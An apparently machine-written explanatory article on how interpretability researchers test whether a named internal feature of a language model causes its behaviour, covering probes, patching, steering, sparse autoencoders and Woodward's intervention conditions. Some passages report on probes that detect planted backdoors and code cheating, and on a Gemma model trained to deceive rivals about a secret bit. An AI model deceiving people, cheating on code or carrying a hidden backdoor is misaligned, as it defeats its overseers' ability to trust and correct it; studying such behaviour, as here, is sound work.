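# Showing That a Named Internal Feature Causes a Learned Model's Behaviour

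## A named feature and the behaviour it is said to cause

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers in the field look for parts of a network's internal state that correlate with something a person can name, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. They often also claim that such a part causes the network to behave in a certain way, meaning that the output would have been different if the part had been different. Naming the part does not establish this causal claim, and neither does evidence that the part and the behaviour occur together.

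The practice is older than the term, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces it back at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn concepts as patterns spread over many units. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued a large amount of information that simple classifiers could read out of networks trained on language. By mid-2024, they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

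### From input to output

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the early model GPT-2 Small), and then update the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from other positions in the text to each vector, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds a non-linear transformation of the result. If h is the vector before a layer, the vector after it is h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)), leaving aside a rescaling step. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score per token, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

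The vectors a model computes between input and output are its internal states. They are numbers in a computer's memory, so a researcher can record any of them, or overwrite one in the middle of a run and let the remaining layers compute from the new value.

### What a feature is and how it gets its label

A feature is a part of the internal state that researchers treat as a single variable, but definitions vary widely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a purely geometric definition, in which a feature is a subspace of the internal state and its meaning is a separate, empirical matter. Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature for a concept only if it predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. This stricter definition already requires features to be causally relevant, so investigating whether they are requires the geometric one.

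The simplest candidate is a single unit, one number in the vector. An ideal unit for "blue" would be large whenever the word came up, stay near zero otherwise, and push the output towards blue things when a researcher raised its value. Many units instead respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

Researchers often represent a feature as a direction, which assigns a fixed weight to every unit. The feature's value is the weighted sum of the units' activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) obtained a "truth direction" by subtracting a model's average internal state over false statements from its average over true ones. If one direction is not enough, a feature can be represented as a small subspace spanned by several.

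A third way to pick out features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than the state has units. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. Each direction in the dictionary then counts as a candidate feature, although two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different dictionaries.

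A label is the name or description that a researcher gives a feature. For a direction like Marks and Tegmark's, the researcher chooses the label before computing anything, by sorting the statements into true and false. With an SAE, a person or another language model writes the label after the SAE is trained, by reading the passages on which an element is most active and describing what they seem to share. As Joshi and colleagues point out, researchers can use a good description to predict when the feature will be active on new text, but not to establish whether the feature helps produce the output.

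The word "feature" can be confusing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it for both a component inside the model and the property that the component represents. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of the representation and the property its content. In those terms, the feature is the vehicle, and its label is a claim about the content.

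### Reading a feature and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property from the model's internal state. High accuracy shows that the state contains information about that property. The other common tools alter the state and record the effect on the output.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average or a value from another input. For a direction r of length 1, zero ablation replaces the state h with h − (r·h)r, which has no component along r.

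Patching replaces all or part of an internal state with its value from a run on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which an experimenter records one component's state while the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserts it while the model completes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

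Steering changes the model's state h to h + αr while the model runs, where r is the feature's direction and the researcher chooses α.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction or subspace so that patching it produces the output a hypothesis predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, illustrates the need for it with a network of two inputs and two internal units. The network returns "true" only when both inputs are 1, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of the two. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and patches in the first unit's value from a run on (1, 1). If that unit held the first input, the answer would become "true", but the output is −0.26, and "true" requires an output above zero. If the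 researcher instead undoes the rotation, replaces the first coordinate with its value from the (1, 1) run and reapplies the rotation, the answer changes to "true", as it should.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a large model in advance, so DAS finds one by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one subspace for each variable in the hypothesis and another for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

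### Four claims in one sentence

Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment that could lead someone to say "the truth feature makes the model answer True". They gave LLaMA-2 models a few short statements, each followed by a verdict, and ended with the statement that Chicago is in Canada, with no verdict. They also ran the models with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and patched the Chicago run with internal states from the Toronto run, one position and one layer at a time.

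Marks and Tegmark measured the behaviour as log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of states affected this value: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, just before the verdict. They thought the states over the end of the statement probably represented truth, so they looked for their direction there.

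The sentence about the truth feature contains four claims:

1. The feature exists as a unit: there is one variable here, and not several or a fragment of one.
2. The label fits: what the variable stands for is truth.
3. Changing the feature changes the answer.
4. The model uses the feature in ordinary runs, when nobody is interfering.

The claim that a feature is a single unit and the claim that it affects the model's answer can fail separately. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, report evidence against the first and for the second. They asked five models to judge simple statements with Yes or No, and trained sets of one to five mutually perpendicular directions. Adding any direction in a set should push the answer on false statements towards Yes, and ablating it should push the answer on true ones towards No. Neither should disturb unrelated tasks. They then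 tested random mixtures of the directions in each set.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablation turned 100% of truthful answers untruthful for every set size. In the smallest Gemma model, the rate was 100% for one or two directions but fell to 27.1% for five. Yu and colleagues trained the directions to flip answers, so the high rates are less surprising than they would otherwise be. Still, a whole range of directions has this effect in the Qwen model, and the result gives no reason to call any one of them the truth feature.

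A wrong label can be harder to notice. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of plain statements about cities and the log probability that the model gave them. When they inserted "not", the correlation became −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still ranked "France" first among countries. A researcher who tested only plain statements could find a direction for probable text and label it truth. Geiger and colleagues found a subtler case in a model that judges whether one sentence entails another. Patching a subspace labelled as the entailment relation between two words had the predicted effect every time, but closer analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, with no separate encoding of the relation.

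A linear probe can detect a property accurately even when steering along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour, as in work cited by Joshi and colleagues.

A patched or steered state may act through a route that is inactive in ordinary runs, so changing behaviour this way does not show that the model normally uses the feature. A model can also use a feature whose removal leaves the answer unchanged, since, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy elsewhere may preserve the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recount an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that it drives behaviour in a way that suits its content.

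### A network with three internal numbers

In a network small enough to write out, arithmetic can show the difference between predicting an output and causing it. This example adapts a three-unit network from Makelov and colleagues, reordering the units and doubling the output. The input x is +1 or −1, equally often. The internal state is (a, b, c), and on every natural input a = x, b = x and c = 0. The output is y = 2b + 4c.

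| x | a | b | c | y = 2b + 4c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

In both rows, y equals both 2a and 2b, so a probe on either a or b would predict y with 100% accuracy. More natural inputs would not distinguish a from b, however many were added, because the two are equal on all of them. But a does not appear in the formula for y. With x = +1, changing a to −1 leaves the output at 2·1 + 4·0 = 2, whereas changing b to −1 gives 2·(−1) + 4·0 = −2.

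The difference matters more for some purposes than for others. Someone who only wants to monitor a model can use a feature like a as long as it stays tied to b. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that detected the inputs that set off a backdoor, which researchers had planted in a language model. The probes scored above 99% on a standard measure of separation (100% is perfect, 50% is chance), and building them did not require knowing how the backdoor worked. Editing a model requires more than this correlation, because deleting a does not change y. Prediction falls between the two, since a forecast based on a holds only on inputs where a and b still agree, and familiar inputs cannot show where they will stop agreeing. Even a feature that passes an ablation test may fail on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues point to ablations that suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, although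 the targeted circuit proved brittle once the prompts changed.

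## What counts as an intervention

In the three-unit network, overwriting *a* did not change the output, but overwriting *b* reversed it. The comparison was easy to interpret because each edit changed a single number. Most experiments don't isolate one variable this cleanly, and an outcome can change when someone manipulates something that does not cause it. Philosophers have two stock examples of this.

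A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm. The reading predicts the storm without causing it, so turning the dial by hand should not affect the weather. But if an experimenter checks the pressure first and sets the dial to match, low readings will still be followed by storms. In another example, a doctor gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own, and they recover faster than untreated patients because they expect to.

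In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward uses both cases against an earlier theory by Peter Menzies and Huw Price. On their view, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The experimenter and the doctor both act freely, but their actions are also linked to the outcome in a way that bypasses the supposed cause. Interventionist accounts therefore drop the appeal to free action and require a "surgical" change, which can affect the outcome only through the variable under test.

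### Setting a value and observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this idea into a notation. A causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes P(y | x), the probability of y given that someone observed x, from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y once someone has set X to x. A storm is more probable given a low barometer reading, but setting the reading to low does not change the probability of a storm.

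A trained network is already a list of equations of this kind. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a network as a deterministic causal model, so the same input and the same edit always give the same output. The only randomness is in the choice of inputs and edits. In the three-unit network (a = b = x, c = 0, y = 2b + 4c), half of the natural runs give y = −2 because x = −1 in half of them.

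| Unit | Chance of y = −2 after observing that the unit is −1 | Chance of y = −2 after setting the unit to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 1 | 1 |

If we observe that a = −1, we know that x was −1, so b must also be −1 and y must be −2. If we instead set a to −1, a no longer depends on x but b still does, so y is −2 only half the time.

We cannot distinguish a from b in natural runs, so we could never fill in the last column by observation alone. Woodward makes the same point about causal models in general. Two sets of equations can imply the same correlations among all the measured variables but different results when someone sets one of those variables.

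### Woodward's four conditions

Pearl defines an intervention as an ideal operation on equations, while Woodward sets out the conditions a real procedure must meet to count as one. Woodward's definition always concerns a pair of variables, so I is an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists four conditions, M1 to M4.

M1 requires I to be the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. Steering breaks this condition because adding −2 to b turns b = x into b = x − 2, which is still −1 or −3 depending on the input. Philosophers call this a soft intervention. Another example is a randomly assigned grant added to people's ordinary income. A soft intervention can still be informative as long as the added amount is uncorrelated with the usual causes of X, so M1 is the safest of the four conditions to relax.

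Under M2, I must not cause Y by a route that avoids X. The placebo violates this condition, as does patching a whole internal state to test one feature. When Marks and Tegmark moved states from the "Toronto" run into the "Chicago" run, they transferred everything those states held about the city, along with any information about truth. The experiment could show which states affected the output, but not that the information about truth was responsible.

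M3 requires that no cause of I also affect Y by a route that avoids X. The experimenter who looks at the pressure before setting the barometer breaks this condition. If a researcher sets a to −1 whenever x is −1, and to +1 otherwise, a and y will agree perfectly across runs, although a has no effect on y. A less obvious violation would be to steer harder on prompts that the model already tends to answer in the desired way. Running every input both with and without the edit avoids the problem.

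M4 requires the other causes of Y to keep their values, except those on the path from I through X to Y. Deleting one element of a sparse autoencoder's description of a state and feeding the result back into the model breaks this condition. The autoencoder only approximates the state, so the edit also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, which may change the output. Because the edit causes this loss, it breaks M2 as well. A fair baseline would feed in the full reconstruction, with the element still present.

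X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) points out in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* that one successful intervention is enough to show this, but a failed one does not rule it out, since another might succeed. Even when X affects Y, every intervention on X alone can fail, because X may raise Y directly and lower it by the same amount through Z. Woodward says that X is then a direct cause of Y but not a total cause, and an experimenter can reveal the direct link by holding Z fixed while changing X.

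### An edit that credits the wrong unit

Researchers often edit a direction rather than a single unit. Suppose a researcher applies the difference-of-averages method to the three-unit network. The average state is (1, 1, 0) when x = +1 and (−1, −1, 0) when x = −1. The difference is (2, 2, 0), and rescaling it to length 1 gives the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The feature's value, v·h, is √2 when x = +1 and −√2 when x = −1.

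To patch the second value into a run with x = +1, the researcher moves the state by −2√2 along v:

(1, 1, 0) − 2√2 · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) − (2, 2, 0) = (−1, −1, 0)

The output falls from 2 to −2. If the researcher had earlier found a with a probe, they might take v to be the same feature, because a and v rise and fall together on every natural input. The experiment would then seem to show that a controls the output, although b caused the whole change. The edit violates M2 when used as a test of a.

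The mistake shows up in two further runs. If the researcher makes the edit and then restores b to +1, y returns to 2. If the researcher restores a instead, y stays at −2. The edit was a valid intervention on the value along v, which does affect the output, but the researcher wrongly reported it as an intervention on a. It is easy to see which units the edit moved and which of them enter the formula for y in a network this small, but in a large model an edit along one direction may move thousands of units, and the researcher has no short formula to check them against.

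### Three kinds of causal question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first is association, which covers what we can infer from an observation, such as a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, which covers what will happen if someone acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third is counterfactual, which covers what would have happened in a single past case if something had been different, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache or it would have gone away anyway. Evidence from a lower level cannot settle a question at a higher one. Even a flawless drug trial does not show whether the drug cured a particular patient, because nobody can see how that same patient would have done without it.

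Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to refusal, where a model declines to carry out a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from the state at some layer, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the state changes how often the model refuses, the state affects refusal under the tested conditions. But it may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt. A counterfactual claim is that, for one prompt the model complied with, a particular change to the state would have made the model refuse.

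In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. The figure is rough because a language model did the main annotation under human oversight, and because the result depends on how much causal meaning one reads into verbs such as "encodes".

Joshi and colleagues also hold that patching does not by itself reach the counterfactual level, because that requires a structural model of how the variables interact. This seems too strict for the scores a network computes. Pearl notes that a full set of structural equations determines the answer to every counterfactual question, and a network is such a set. If x = +1 gave y = 2, rerunning the same input with b set to −1 shows what y would have been. When the input is recorded, there are no hidden circumstances to infer, as there would be with a patient.

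An intervention's effect is harder to isolate in sampled text, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a rerun may differ by chance alone. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates this randomness from the model's computation by treating sampling as adding a random number to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Given an observed sentence, the paper's algorithm draws random numbers that could have produced it, then runs the edited model with the same numbers. The result still depends partly on a convention, because two ways of adding randomness can give the same probabilities under every intervention but different counterfactual sentences.

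### Contrast, background and measure

Woodward defines an effect as the value of Y under do(X = x) minus its value under do(X = x′), in a given background. With x = +1, moving b from +1 to −1 lowers y by 4, while setting b to 0, its average, lowers y by only 2. Both numbers are correct, so a claim about "the effect of b" is incomplete unless it states which two values of b are being compared.

When causes interact, the effect of changing one depends on the background. In the network that returns "true" only when both inputs are 1, changing the first input from 0 to 1 changes the answer only if the second is 1. The average effect over prompts can therefore be small even when the effect on some prompts is large. The choice of measure can also hide an effect. Lowering b from 1 to 0.5 lowers y from 2 to 1, but the network's answer stays the same if it depends only on whether y is positive.

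Asiaee proposes writing every reported effect as the average of a score over stated populations of inputs and edits. An experiment that swaps each of several internal values with probability 0.1 tests the explanation under mild disturbance, and raising the probability to 0.5 changes the claim being tested. One score for patching compares the clean run that supplies the patch, the corrupted run before patching, and the corrupted run after patching.

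recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Take x = +1 as the clean input and x = −1 as the corrupted one. Patching b gives (2 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 1, which is full recovery, and patching a gives (−2 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0. Asiaee limits the score to between 0 and 1. This simplifies the statistics, but a patch that pushes the output the wrong way then gets the same score as one that does nothing. By the simplest bound in the paper, estimating the average score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and the researcher must fix that number before looking at the results.

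### Is the definition circular?

An intervention on X is itself a cause of X, and all four conditions use causal language, so critics have long objected that this account of causation is circular. Woodward concedes that it cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but denies that this makes it useless. To check the conditions, an experimenter needs to know how the intervention I is related to X and to the other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y, so an experiment can still be used to find that out.

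Woodward's account of causation also has real content, since it conflicts with rival theories. On his account, a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, because watering would have saved it. A theory that requires energy or momentum to pass from cause to effect has to deny this. Ablation experiments fit Woodward's account, since they treat a feature's absence as a possible cause of the model's behaviour.

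Woodward's reply works well for single units, because the network's wiring is known and a researcher can check which numbers an edit changes. It works less well when the choice of variables is itself in question. Hoffmann-Kolss imagines giving a painkiller to someone with an apple allergy to find out whether the person's headache affects a rash. She then considers an artificial variable that is true if the person eats apples or takes no painkiller. This variable can affect the rash, through the apples, and is correlated with the painkiller by definition. An older wording of Woodward's conditions forbids any correlation between the intervention and another cause of the outcome, so the painkiller does not qualify as an intervention, and the same construction disqualifies every other intervention.

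Ignoring correlations that hold by definition makes the problem worse. The account requires the experimenter to hold other variables fixed, and once the person has taken the painkiller, the artificial variable stays true only if the person eats an apple. The rash then appears, and the account wrongly identifies the headache's disappearance as the cause. Hoffmann-Kolss would exclude variables that lump together very different causal powers. This remedy is sensible, but it requires experimenters to judge which variables are legitimate before the experiment, and anyone who picks features out of an internal state must do the same.

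### Must the intervention be possible?

The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. Perhaps any physical process that moved it would also disturb the sea by some other route and so violate M2. Woodward thinks the causal claim still holds, because we can use Newtonian theory to calculate what would happen if the moon's pull alone were different. He requires a coherent description of the change and a well-grounded way to work out its consequences.

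An even weaker definition would count plugging a new value into an equation as an intervention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward credits the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock with the objection that a person can also solve the equation backwards and calculate the moon's pull from the tides, even though the tides don't cause that pull. This objection doesn't apply to networks, because the order of computation fixes the direction of causation. In the three-unit network, y = −2 implies b = −1 on natural inputs, but overwriting y at the end of a run doesn't change b.

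### Setting a value and setting the named feature

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of ablations in language models, describes causal work on networks as almost the reverse of causal work elsewhere. Researchers know every parameter of the causal model, can read all its variables at once and can make long chains of interventions quickly. But the parameters have no obvious meaning, and the right unit of analysis is unclear. A researcher can set a unit to zero without further definition, but to set "truth" to false, someone must first specify which numbers to change and by how much.

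Medicine has a similar difficulty with variables that combine others. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls an intervention on body-mass index ill-defined unless the researcher specifies the method, because diet, exercise and surgery all lower the index and may have different effects. Researchers assigned people to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and reached conflicting conclusions about the effect on heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) traces the conflict to LDL and HDL, two components of the total that have opposite effects on the disease. A diet can raise the total by raising either one.

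*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) concludes that a causal claim about such a total needs an explicit rule for how its components change. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) gives one example, in which the other components stay fixed and LDL absorbs the whole difference. The need for a rule is easy to see in the three-unit network. With x = +1, the sum a + b is 2, and there are many ways to set it to 0:

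| How a + b becomes 0 | y |
|---|---|
| a = −1, b = +1 | 2 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 |
| a = +1, b = −1 | −2 |

Zero ablation along v picks the middle row, because it moves the state by the shortest possible distance. This is a convention of the method, and it carries no information about which unit the output depends on. (Whether a higher-level property can be a cause in addition to its components is a separate dispute.)

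Features can also overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, adding 5 units of the first raises the reading along the second by 1.5. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) tries to reduce such interference by making the features almost perpendicular, and Joshi and colleagues report that the approach had some success. But perpendicular directions can still be the wrong ones. In the three-unit network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are exactly perpendicular, but each mixes a with b.

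Ravfogel and colleagues measured how far the effects of supposedly surgical changes spread. They altered two language models by several methods, one of which edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. For each altered model, they took 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia openings and used the model to generate counterparts with the same random numbers. A surgical change should have barely changed the text. Even the factual edits, which were the most precise, produced an edit distance of 10–15% between the original and new text. Some of that difference arises because one changed token alters everything after it, so the figure probably overstates the disturbance inside the model.

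Edits can also fail by pushing the network into states it never normally enters, a risk that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines. But even an edit that changes only one direction doesn't show that the feature's label is correct. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that matches "honesty" in a dataset where the honest texts are also more formal. Steering along it may reliably change the model's behaviour, but the result would support the label "formality" equally well. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs examples that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest.

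## Features that can be read but are not used

A probe can detect the intended property almost without error in a part of the network that has no effect on the behaviour in question. This problem is separate from mislabelling, in which a probe meant to detect honesty, for example, detects formality instead.

One reason a feature can be readable but unused is a shared cause, like the input that sets both a and b in the three-unit network. Something similar can happen when a fact from the prompt remains in a model's internal states. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, put a secret bit (0 or 1) in the prompt, and a probe could read it from layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B onwards. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe did no better than chance until after layer 16. A probe near the end of the network may therefore be reading a leftover copy of a stated bit,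 whether or not the model still needs it.

Later layers may also respond very little to the part of the state that holds the information. A small change v in the state changes the output scores by about Jv, where the matrix J gives each score's sensitivity to each unit. In the three-unit network J is (0, 2, 4), so changing a does not affect the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, computed such sensitivities for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Typically only the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total, had much effect on the output. Ordinary training does not restrict a probe to those directions.

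### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with hidden layers can learn a task that the network never learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a task such as tagging words as nouns or verbs, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to store these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. On states from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with hidden layers scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 4.5 points, the probe's selectivity. Linear probes reached similar accuracy on the real tags with higher selectivity.

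Comparing a probe with one trained on control labels still catches errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe seemed to find the colour of an object in all six models, with the right answer among its top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. A probe trained on control labels did as well or better in every model. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well just by learning which answers were common.

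A control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates. In Jayabahu's experiments, the model was supposed to tell an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite. On ally prompts, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could be reading either. Jayabahu tested such a probe on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive rivals every time. As a truth detector, it scored 0.006 on rival prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. As a detector of the required answer, the same probe would score 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the true bit was still readable.

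Even a selective probe with the right label shows only that the information is there. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, another early language model, uses such information. They erased properties such as part of speech from its states before the layer that predicts words, then looked for a change in the output. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT used the property for its predictions.

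### A truth probe split into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the same distinction to the components of a single probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as True or False. The statements covered subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, in plain and negated form. At layer 20, a truth direction w separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98 on the scale above.

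Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. The probe ranking used |w·d|, the overlap between the probe and the feature's direction d. The sensitivity ranking used how steeply the behaviour measure, the score for True minus the score for False, changed with the feature's activity. The top 16 features in the two rankings had 2 in common, and the top 200 had 22. Random rankings would share about 0.02 and 2.4, so the overlap was small but far above chance.

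They next removed features and counted how many answers flipped. The top 16 features in the two rankings had too few in common, so they drew shared features from longer lists. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. Every answer was still a valid True or False.

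The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the 1,600 statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features flipped 12.2% of answers (about 98), and probe-only features flipped 8.5% (about 68). Some of the larger gap may therefore have come from choosing and testing features on the same statements, although the sets also differed in size.

A further comparison, averaged over five samples of 600 statements, makes the result harder to summarise as "the probe reads features that the model doesn't use":

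| What was removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by probe weight and activity together | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| Top 16 by probe weight alone | 6.1% |
| Top 16 by output sensitivity alone | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe direction as a whole clearly affects the answers. The features with the highest output sensitivity did no better than those with the highest probe weight, so it would be wrong to treat the sensitivity ranking as a list of what the model uses. The most effective small set was chosen using both the probe and how active each feature was. Activity matters because a feature that is never active contributes nothing, however well it lines up with the probe. But inactivity doesn't fully explain why probe weight alone did poorly, because removing the 16 features it selected took away 13.9%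 of the state's length, against 5.7% for the shared features. The experiment shows that a probe's weights alone are not enough to identify which components carry its effect, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

The method also depends on how well the SAE captures the probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a second probe, which detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, and found that only 26% of the probe's signal survived the SAE's reconstruction. Removing SAE features then left the probe's readings of the original state almost unchanged. A researcher who hadn't checked how much of the signal survived could have concluded that the model doesn't use the direction, when the SAE had failed to capture it.

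### Is "truth" the right label?

Removing the 16 shared features from 800 runs changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The rates differ less than the counts, because 710 of the 800 answers were True to begin with. About 12% of the True answers flipped, and 4% of the False ones. Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features control a bias in the output and that removing them does not restore honesty. If so, "readiness to answer True" would describe the features at least as well as "truth".

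In the published totals, 90 answers flipped and the number of correct answers fell by 58, so 74 flips must have made a correct answer wrong and 16 a wrong answer correct. At least 70 of the 86 changes from True to False were therefore on true statements. More than a fifth of the True answers to true statements flipped, but less than a twentieth of those to false statements did.

This is what we would expect if the features were active on true statements and supported the answer True. But a uniform push towards False could have the same result. The model had instructions to call true statements False, so its True answers to them may already have been close to switching. A researcher could separate the two labels by comparing the average change in the behaviour measure on true and false statements. A uniform push would change both averages by the same amount, however many answers flipped.

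The effect also varied by subject. In a balanced sample, removing the shared features flipped 24% of answers about Spanish translations but none about animal classes or negated statements about inventors. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model's answers in those two sets were too far from the threshold between answers to flip. That may be right, but until someone checks the behaviour measure for those sets, the evidence for a general truth feature is weaker than the overall flip rate makes it appear.

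### Readable variables that gave little control

Several other studies from 2026 found a variable that a probe could read well, but then failed to use it to change the model's behaviour. They differ in how much can be concluded from the failure.

People tend to take different risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. A direction computed at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts ranked the settled case higher in 91% of 756 new pairs. Walsh and Barkett then steered along this direction while the model chose wagers of 1 to 1,000 francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, but the median change was zero at every steering strength, and steering the opposite way also raised wagers slightly.

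Walsh and Barkett take the lack of a reversal as evidence that the steering was not too weak, which is unconvincing because an edit that is too weak would also leave only noise in both directions. When they asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled, steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, or lowered it to 12% the other way. That test used a slightly different steering direction, and some of its prompts had duplicated instructions. Still, an edit that barely changes how the model classifies the outcome is a poor test of whether the classification affects the wager.

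Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, had a similar problem with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A linear probe at the first layer of its language model accounted for 95% of the variation in how much of a task remained. They edited the state so that this probe registered more progress, but the robot's movements did not shift towards those of a later stage. Probes at later layers also registered no change, so the edit had disappeared before reaching most of the network. The experiment therefore can't show whether the movements depend on progress, and they acknowledge that they tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

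*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes the most thorough search for an effect. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved accuracy on the test questions. The main set-up changed accuracy by −0.2 points, and a statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 2.5 points in either direction. The same steering code could change how often the model refused requests, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

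Even so, Liu did not find that the direction was unused. In three set-ups Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers but did not make them more accurate overall. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. A small network trained to edit the state raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The information was evidently linked to computations that affect the answer, but adding a fixed amount of one direction did not correct the errors.

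### Why a failed attempt proves little

Jayabahu's deceptive Gemma model shows most clearly that a model may use a feature even when steering with it fails. The model always told a rival the opposite of the secret bit, so its answer had to depend on the bit somehow. Yet adding the direction from which the bit could be read perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a larger addition made 57% of answers truthful when the bit was 1. But Jayabahu added the same amount on every run, so the addition could have made the model more likely to answer "1" whatever the bit was.

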